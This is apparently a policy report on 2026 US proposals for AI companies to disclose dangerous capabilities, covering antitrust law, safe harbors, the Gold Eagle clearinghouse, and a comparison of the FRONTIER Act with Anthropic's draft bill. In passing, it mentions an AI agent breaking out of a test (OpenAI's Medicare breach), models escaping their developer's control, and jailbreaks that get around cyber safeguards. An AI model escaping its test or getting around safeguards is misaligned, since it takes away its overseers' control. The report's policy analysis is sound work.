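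Meserole also argued that the hacking abilities of models like Anthropic's Mythos should not have surprised anyone. In early 2025 researchers predicted that the best score on a software engineering test would reach 87 percent a year later, and Mythos scored 93 percent. Officials could therefore learn a lot from public trends, but a DNA supplier couldn't learn from a trend in test scores that its software had stopped working.

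By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share evidence that Chinese developers were copying their models through distillation (training a model on another's answers), according to unnamed people cited in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI confirmed its part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, describes this as a plan the companies announced, but the news report mentions no announcement.

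Information about distillation is easy to share because it exposes a foreign competitor's conduct, not the company's own. Companies also have a strong commercial motive to share it, since US officials estimate that distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in profit each year. But people familiar with the effort said that uncertainty about antitrust law was limiting what the companies exchanged. The companies wanted to share in this case, though such uncertainty could also serve as an excuse for hiding their failures.

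### The antitrust problem

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. They usually judge other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) thinks most exchanges of incident reports and test results would probably pass this test. Exchanges that reveal prices or launch dates are riskier, and access to a rival's unreleased model could reveal both.

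The uncertainty still discourages companies, because federal agencies, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue. Felstead surveys four remedies.

| Remedy | What it would do | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Widen the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Extend the law that guarantees research ventures the rule of reason, so that it covers some safety pauses | Congress has to act |
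| Pass an exemption modeled on the 2015 cybersecurity act | Make it lawful to exchange information about frontier model risks | Congress has to act |
| Issue new federal guidelines | Replace general guidelines that the agencies withdrew in December 2024, and add a safe harbor for AI safety work | Private plaintiffs can still sue, and a new administration can change course |
| Request a business review letter | Get the Justice Department to state whether it intends to sue over a particular plan | The department may decline to answer, or change its mind later |

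Felstead favors the exemption, and the Law Reform Institute has drafted one. But companies needn't wait for Congress, because the research act already covers joint testing and exchanges of research information. A venture that notifies the government can limit its liability to actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. If companies estimate a 1 percent chance of losing a case over $300 million in harm, notification cuts their expected loss from $9 million to $3 million. They could also request a review letter now. Felstead suspects they haven't because they would be more exposed than before if the government refused to answer.

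Antitrust law is most likely to prevent companies from agreeing to pause. If the toxin finding led six developers to promise each other to delay similar models, a court might treat the promise as an illegal restriction of output. The developers could lawfully wait if each decided to on its own, or if a law required it. A federal coordinator has an advantage over the Forum because it can warn every developer at once without any of them making an agreement. The developers' legal position would be less certain if an official informally asked them all to pause.

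### A target for spies

An office that collected reports on what the most dangerous models can do would be a target for foreign intelligence services. To reduce this risk, the 2024 plan called for the coordinator to collect only the information it needed to sort reports and to protect it with very strong security. Kolt and colleagues likewise make information security a requirement for any recipient. Leaving training methods out of the reports limits the damage from a theft, but a spy would still learn which company's model was most worth stealing.

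The working groups may be a greater weakness than the coordinator. For a biological report, the plan suggests up to 16 offices besides the lead agency. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of leaking the report in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 15 percent. Sending the full report to only three offices and a short warning to the others would lower the chance of the full report leaking to about 3 percent, but an office that received only the warning might miss something that only it could recognize.

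The list of offices is also a problem for companies that fear punishment, because it includes the Justice Department, for cases that might lead to prosecution, and the Commerce bureau that administers export controls. The researchers wanted reports to carry no regulatory risk, but they also expected officials to "request or compel" better security from developers. Unlike NASA, agencies that can act on a report about an AI model often also have the power to act against the model's developer.

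### Who decides how serious it is?

Agencies may disagree about a report for good reasons. Their officials may all think an attack would kill 10,000 people but differ on how likely it is. An official who puts the likelihood at 1 in 100 expects 100 deaths, while one who puts it at 1 in 10,000 expects one death.

The researchers proposed a scale that sorts reports by what officials should do, like the one CISA uses for software flaws, with categories such as "track", "attend" and "act". Two agencies with different estimates of the danger might still agree that someone should act this week. The researchers warned that words alone wouldn't be enough, because one person might take "high" danger to mean ten expected deaths and another a thousand. The jailbreak scale that Anthropic is drafting with its partners doesn't meet this need, because it covers ways around cyber safeguards, not everything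 a model can do.

In a dispute about the evidence, such as the one over Amazon's report on Fable 5, the plan would have officials test comparable models to see whether the ability was already widespread. This would be more useful than a scale, which can't settle such disputes. The lead agency would coordinate the response, and the White House would take over if hundreds of lives were at stake.

### Can a safe harbor protect a negligent company?

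Suppose the company in the example reports the toxin on March 4 but releases the model in July without adequate protections, and someone uses it to poison people. The victims' chances in court would depend on how Congress had written the safe harbor. If it protected only the act of reporting, they could sue over the release and use the report to prove that the company knew of the danger. If it also kept the report out of court, they would have to prove the company's knowledge with other evidence, such as internal emails. If it shielded the company from liability for any hazard it had reported, they would lose, and companies could avoid liability for a known hazard by reporting it.

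Kolt and colleagues propose protection from liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework". This wording fits either of the narrower versions better than the broadest one. The penalties they propose for misreporting don't fully resolve the objection, because the company in this example reported truthfully and then behaved recklessly.

One suggested model, environmental regulation, offers a better answer. The Environmental Protection Agency waives the punitive part of a fine for a company that finds its own violation, discloses it within 21 days and generally corrects it within 60. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that cause serious harm, and the agency can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rules. A similar rule for AI would protect a company that reported a dangerous capability and dealt with it before release.

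It is hard to decide when a company has dealt with a reported capability, because no developer can promise that nobody will get past its safeguards. Someone would have to judge whether the safeguards were good enough, and if the coordinator did so, companies would start to see it as a licensing office. A court could instead make that judgment after an accident, which would keep the coordinator out of release decisions but leave companies less certain whether their safeguards were adequate.

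### Reports that help the reporter

A company may report abilities that make its models look impressive and stay quiet about the ones that would delay a launch. To counter this, the coordinated disclosure plan would accept reports from many other people, improve the government's own tests and penalize companies that fail to report. Kolt and colleagues propose that independent auditors look for misreporting. They admit that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously.

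The proposed rule that only contributors receive information is easy to exploit. If six companies take part, one could submit a trivial finding and receive five serious ones from the others. An auditor or coordinator would have to judge the quality of contributions, which is harder than counting them. Reports from evaluators and employees help more, because they raise the chance of discovery, d.

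### What governments have adopted

The closest federal version of the coordinator is Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that Executive Order 14409 called for. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) describes it as a joint project of the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon, in which industry and government engineers sort and fix flaws together. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, Carnegie Mellon University's existing disclosure platform passes the findings on.

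Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the arrangement included developers of open-source AI models. The White House's August framework for early access excludes those models. Officials did not name the companies taking part. Mondaq advises companies considering the arrangement to look into how it will handle liability and confidentiality.

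Gold Eagle uses the same basic chain of finder, coordinator and defender as the 2024 plan, but its public descriptions cover software flaws, not the abilities of the model that found them, so a report about a toxin wouldn't fit. The planned federal AI information-sharing center might have accepted a wider range of reports, but according to FDD, a senior CISA official said in February 2026 that there was no timeline for opening it.

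California and the EU have adopted parts of these proposals, such as protection for employees and fines for failing to report, but neither has created an office that receives reports of dangerous capabilities and coordinates the agencies that could respond.

The companies may set up their own institution first. AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a self-regulatory body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. The three companies hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to people cited in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. That would be an important difference from the stockbrokers' regulator, which answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission. A private body could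 require its members to report dangerous abilities, but a government agency would still have to take the toxin report and act on it.

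## Bills in Congress in 2026: what firms would disclose and what they would get

Unlike a private standards body, which can bind only its members, Congress could require every frontier developer to report to the government. By December 2026, it had passed no law that did so. The three proposals most relevant to disclosure were a bipartisan House draft from June; the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft; and a draft bill that Anthropic circulated among congressional offices.

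### Where the proposals stand

On June 4 Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had attacked Biden's reporting duty, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix 2026) reports that the draft's main duties would apply to companies that have trained a frontier model and earn at least $500 million a year. These companies would have to report critical safety incidents and undergo outside audits. In exchange, the draft would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models.

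The draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its writers split it up, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The rules for frontier models became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Instead, Trahan spent November reworking the bill, and Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026). The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January.

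Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on October 16, and two days later the company promised to revise it. On November 5, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, still described the bill as an early, private draft.

### What companies would have to disclose

The table relies on the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and, for most of Anthropic's draft, on Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. A dash means that the sources cited here don't mention the term.

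| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosures | Critical safety incidents | Incidents within 72 hours, quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, test results at release | Critical safety incidents, safety plans, a report on each new model |
| Recipient | Federal government | Commerce Department, and state attorneys general who ask | Commerce Department |
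| Confidentiality | — | Only officials who need a report may see it; a public-records exemption covers evaluators' reports | — |
| Limits on use | — | None | — |
| Liability protection | — | For evaluators only | State liability law still applies |
| Evaluators | Outside auditors | Organizations that Commerce licenses | Organizations that register with Commerce |
| Power to block a model | — | Commerce, if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
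| State laws | No rules on model development for three years | No new duties on risk disclosure, audits or incident reports | Overrides rules on the same three subjects |

The FRONTIER Act's list of incidents resembles California's, but it would count a theft of model weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. The bill doesn't define "loss of control". If the term covers an agent that breaks out of a test, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach to Commerce by August 15, three days after its security team documented it. The bill would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia.

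The exemption from the Freedom of Information Act covers what evaluators and developers submit under the section on outside evaluation, but not incident reports, which fall under a different section. A company that reported an incident would have to rely on the ordinary exemption for trade secrets.

### What companies would get

Uniform rules are the most obvious benefit. A company could report an incident once, to the Commerce Department, instead of meeting separate deadlines in California and New York. The FRONTIER Act would override state laws on just three subjects, with no end date. The June draft would have overridden many more state laws, but only for three years.

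Even under a single set of rules, a company could face lawsuits from many states, because any state attorney general could opt in to receive incident reports and sue over violations of the reporting rules. But the bill would pause a state's case if the US attorney general brought one over the same violations.

The bill would also limit how federal officials can stop a model. The commerce secretary could suspend one for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, but would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem first. In an emergency the secretary could skip the notice, but would have to explain why in writing. The company could demand a hearing, see the evidence and get a decision within 30 days. A longer suspension would need a full written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it.

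In June 2026 Anthropic got a 90-minute deadline and a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that gave no supporting facts. The FRONTIER Act would make its procedure the only way for any official, "including the President", to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick's letter cited a different reason, the danger that foreign military intelligence might get the models, and the Pentagon based its designation on supply-chain law. Officials could keep using those grounds, although a company could argue in court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

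Anthropic's draft would go further by requiring Commerce to persuade a federal judge in Washington before suspending a model. Commerce would have to show that the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend the model.

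The FRONTIER Act gives developers no safe harbor for what they report. Licensed evaluators would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they committed willful misconduct, but the developer that supplied the information would have no such immunity. The bill also doesn't restrict how the government uses the reports, so an export-control official at Commerce could plausibly claim a need to read an incident report and then act on it.

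### A dangerous capability a week before release

Suppose one of the largest developers plans to release a model on Monday, June 7, 2027. On May 31 its testers find that the model can take over the control systems of a common type of water-treatment plant. Nobody has used the model in an attack. Suppose also that one of the three proposals is fully in force in its 2026 form.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the discovery would not trigger the 72-hour notice, because a newly found ability is not a critical safety incident. Commerce would be more likely to hear about it from the company's evaluator. If the evaluator decided on June 2 that its earlier approval of the company's safeguards no longer held, it would have until June 9, two days after the release, to report this. If it also thought a catastrophe was imminent, it would have to alert Commerce by June 5, and the secretary could then suspend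 the release that weekend.

The evaluator has to know about the finding first. The bill entitles it to information "upon request" but doesn't clearly require the company to report an unexpected finding without being asked. If nobody asked, the company's main federal deadline for disclosing the finding would be the model's release, when it would have to publish its test results. It could redact dangerous details from the public version, but Commerce would get the full text. If the company cancelled the release and used the model in-house, the finding should appear in its next quarterly summary.

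Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator who finished an assessment on June 2 and found an imminent risk would also have until June 5 to tell Commerce, which would then have one weekend to convince a judge. The company would risk less by being open with its evaluator, but the public would be less protected if the safeguards were bad.

The June draft would probably not have required an immediate report either. Hendrix notes that DLA Piper's lawyers thought the draft's frontier rules drew on state laws. California's law treats a dangerous ability as an incident only once something else has gone wrong. An outside auditor might have caught the problem, but states could not have closed the reporting gap for three years.

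### Does a high bar make companies more open?

A company that expects officials to intervene only in extreme cases has less to fear from disclosing a problem, but also less to fear from being caught hiding one. Suppose a suspension costs the company in the example $450 million, and hiding the finding for 45 days adds $45 million in fines. If officials have a low bar for intervening, they suspend the model 20 percent of the time when the company discloses the finding and 80 percent of the time when they catch the company hiding it. A high bar cuts those chances to 2 percent and 8 percent. These numbers are invented, except that the fine follows the FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day.

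| What the company does | Expected cost, low bar | Expected cost, high bar |
|---|---|---|
| Discloses the finding | $90 million | $9 million |
| Hides it, with a 10 percent chance of discovery | $40.5 million | $8.1 million |
| Hides it, with a 30 percent chance of discovery | $121.5 million | $24.3 million |

With either bar, the company is better off hiding the finding if the chance of discovery is 10 percent and disclosing it if the chance is 30 percent. A good evaluator would therefore change the company's decision more than a high bar would.

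A chance to fix the problem could also encourage disclosure. If an early warning gave the company time for a repair that cut its risk of suspension under the low bar from 20 percent to 5 percent, disclosure would cost $22.5 million. That is less than hiding the finding would cost, even at the lower chance of discovery. The FRONTIER Act gives companies a chance to fix the problem, but it gives the same chance to a company caught hiding a finding, which weakens the incentive to disclose.

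Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator can lose its license if a model it approved turns out to have inadequate protections, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended a sufficient remedy. This gives evaluators a strong incentive to report problems in writing. Anthropic's draft has no licensing system for auditors. In a comment collected in thezvi's blog post *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Charlie Bullock of LawAI warned that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome audits, though he thought the draft gave auditors better access to information than the FRONTIER Act did.

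### Who supports the bargain

The software industry's main trade groups backed the June draft, while Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO objected to its limits on state laws. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also objected, warning that the tech industry would use the three-year freeze to challenge state laws in court (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). One of them, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought the loss of state laws would make it harmful overall.

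The FRONTIER Act narrowed that trade, which won over some skeptics. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that favors AI regulation, called the bill an improvement but said it still needed critical changes. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent evaluation, praised its licensing system but wanted the government to be able to press companies to fix weaknesses before a catastrophe was imminent.

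Anthropic's draft got a much worse reception from people who usually agree with the company about AI's dangers. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, pointed out that the draft was weaker than existing state laws on some points, including reporting deadlines and internal use. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, objected that it would stop states from suspending a dangerous model while making it very hard for the federal government to do so. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, made the opposite complaint, that its rules could reach much of Silicon Valley and hurt startups, according to the Russian report *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026).

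### Are companies writing their own rules?

Critics made this charge before the leak. In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked senators to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, rejected any role for the companies in writing regulations and proposed making them liable for recklessly designed agents, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026).

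Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied for the company in a statement that appears in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He wrote that lawmakers had wanted to see Anthropic's June proposals written as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything the company hoped would become law. He argued that common federal standards make sense for incident reports and public disclosure of tests, and promised clearer protection for states' powers. He also said Anthropic would reconsider the risk thresholds and propose ways to stop developers from seeking out lenient evaluators.

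Anthropic's draft was most favorable to the company on the points where the company had the most at stake. The draft would still impose real burdens on Anthropic, and companies normally tell lawmakers which rules they could accept. The FRONTIER Act would have Commerce set minimum requirements for developers' safety plans within 180 days, whereas Bullock found almost no such rulemaking in Anthropic's version. Anthropic had also written in June that Congress should override state law only with a regime at least as strong as its own best proposals, and critics thought the draft did not meet that standard.

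The companies' better argument is that they will share more if they can predict what officials will do with the information. Anthropic's experience in June supports this, and Bullock acknowledged that someone who took safety seriously might still want weaker emergency powers if they distrusted the president. But officials can be predictable without having to meet a high bar for acting. With the FRONTIER Act's written reasons, hearings and time limits, companies would know what to expect and Commerce could still act quickly.

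### What may change in 2027

On November 19 Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she had not yet published the full text. The revised bill would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures about AI systems that help build their successors, according to Politico reporting that Lau and colleagues cite.

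This would take away much of what companies were supposed to get, because they would owe the federal government more information and still have to follow stricter state laws. At the December panel that Keith covered, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections. States would then have less reason to go further, and companies would get something close to uniform rules without a ban. Otherwise, the main benefit left for companies would be the limits on emergency orders, if Trahan keeps them.

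Senators have discussed a similar trade. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz worked on a bill. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, but the talks had stalled by September 29, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

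Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat who could chair the Senate Commerce Committee in January, published a framework in October that would require developers to disclose "material safety and security risks" as well as incidents. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes no exemption from state law in return. The company with the water-plant finding would then probably have to disclose it even though nothing had gone wrong. Democrats will hold about 56 Senate seats, fewer than the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster, and Trump has repeatedly rejected calls for more AI regulation. The framework's supporters will therefore probably have to offer companies or Republicans something in exchange.
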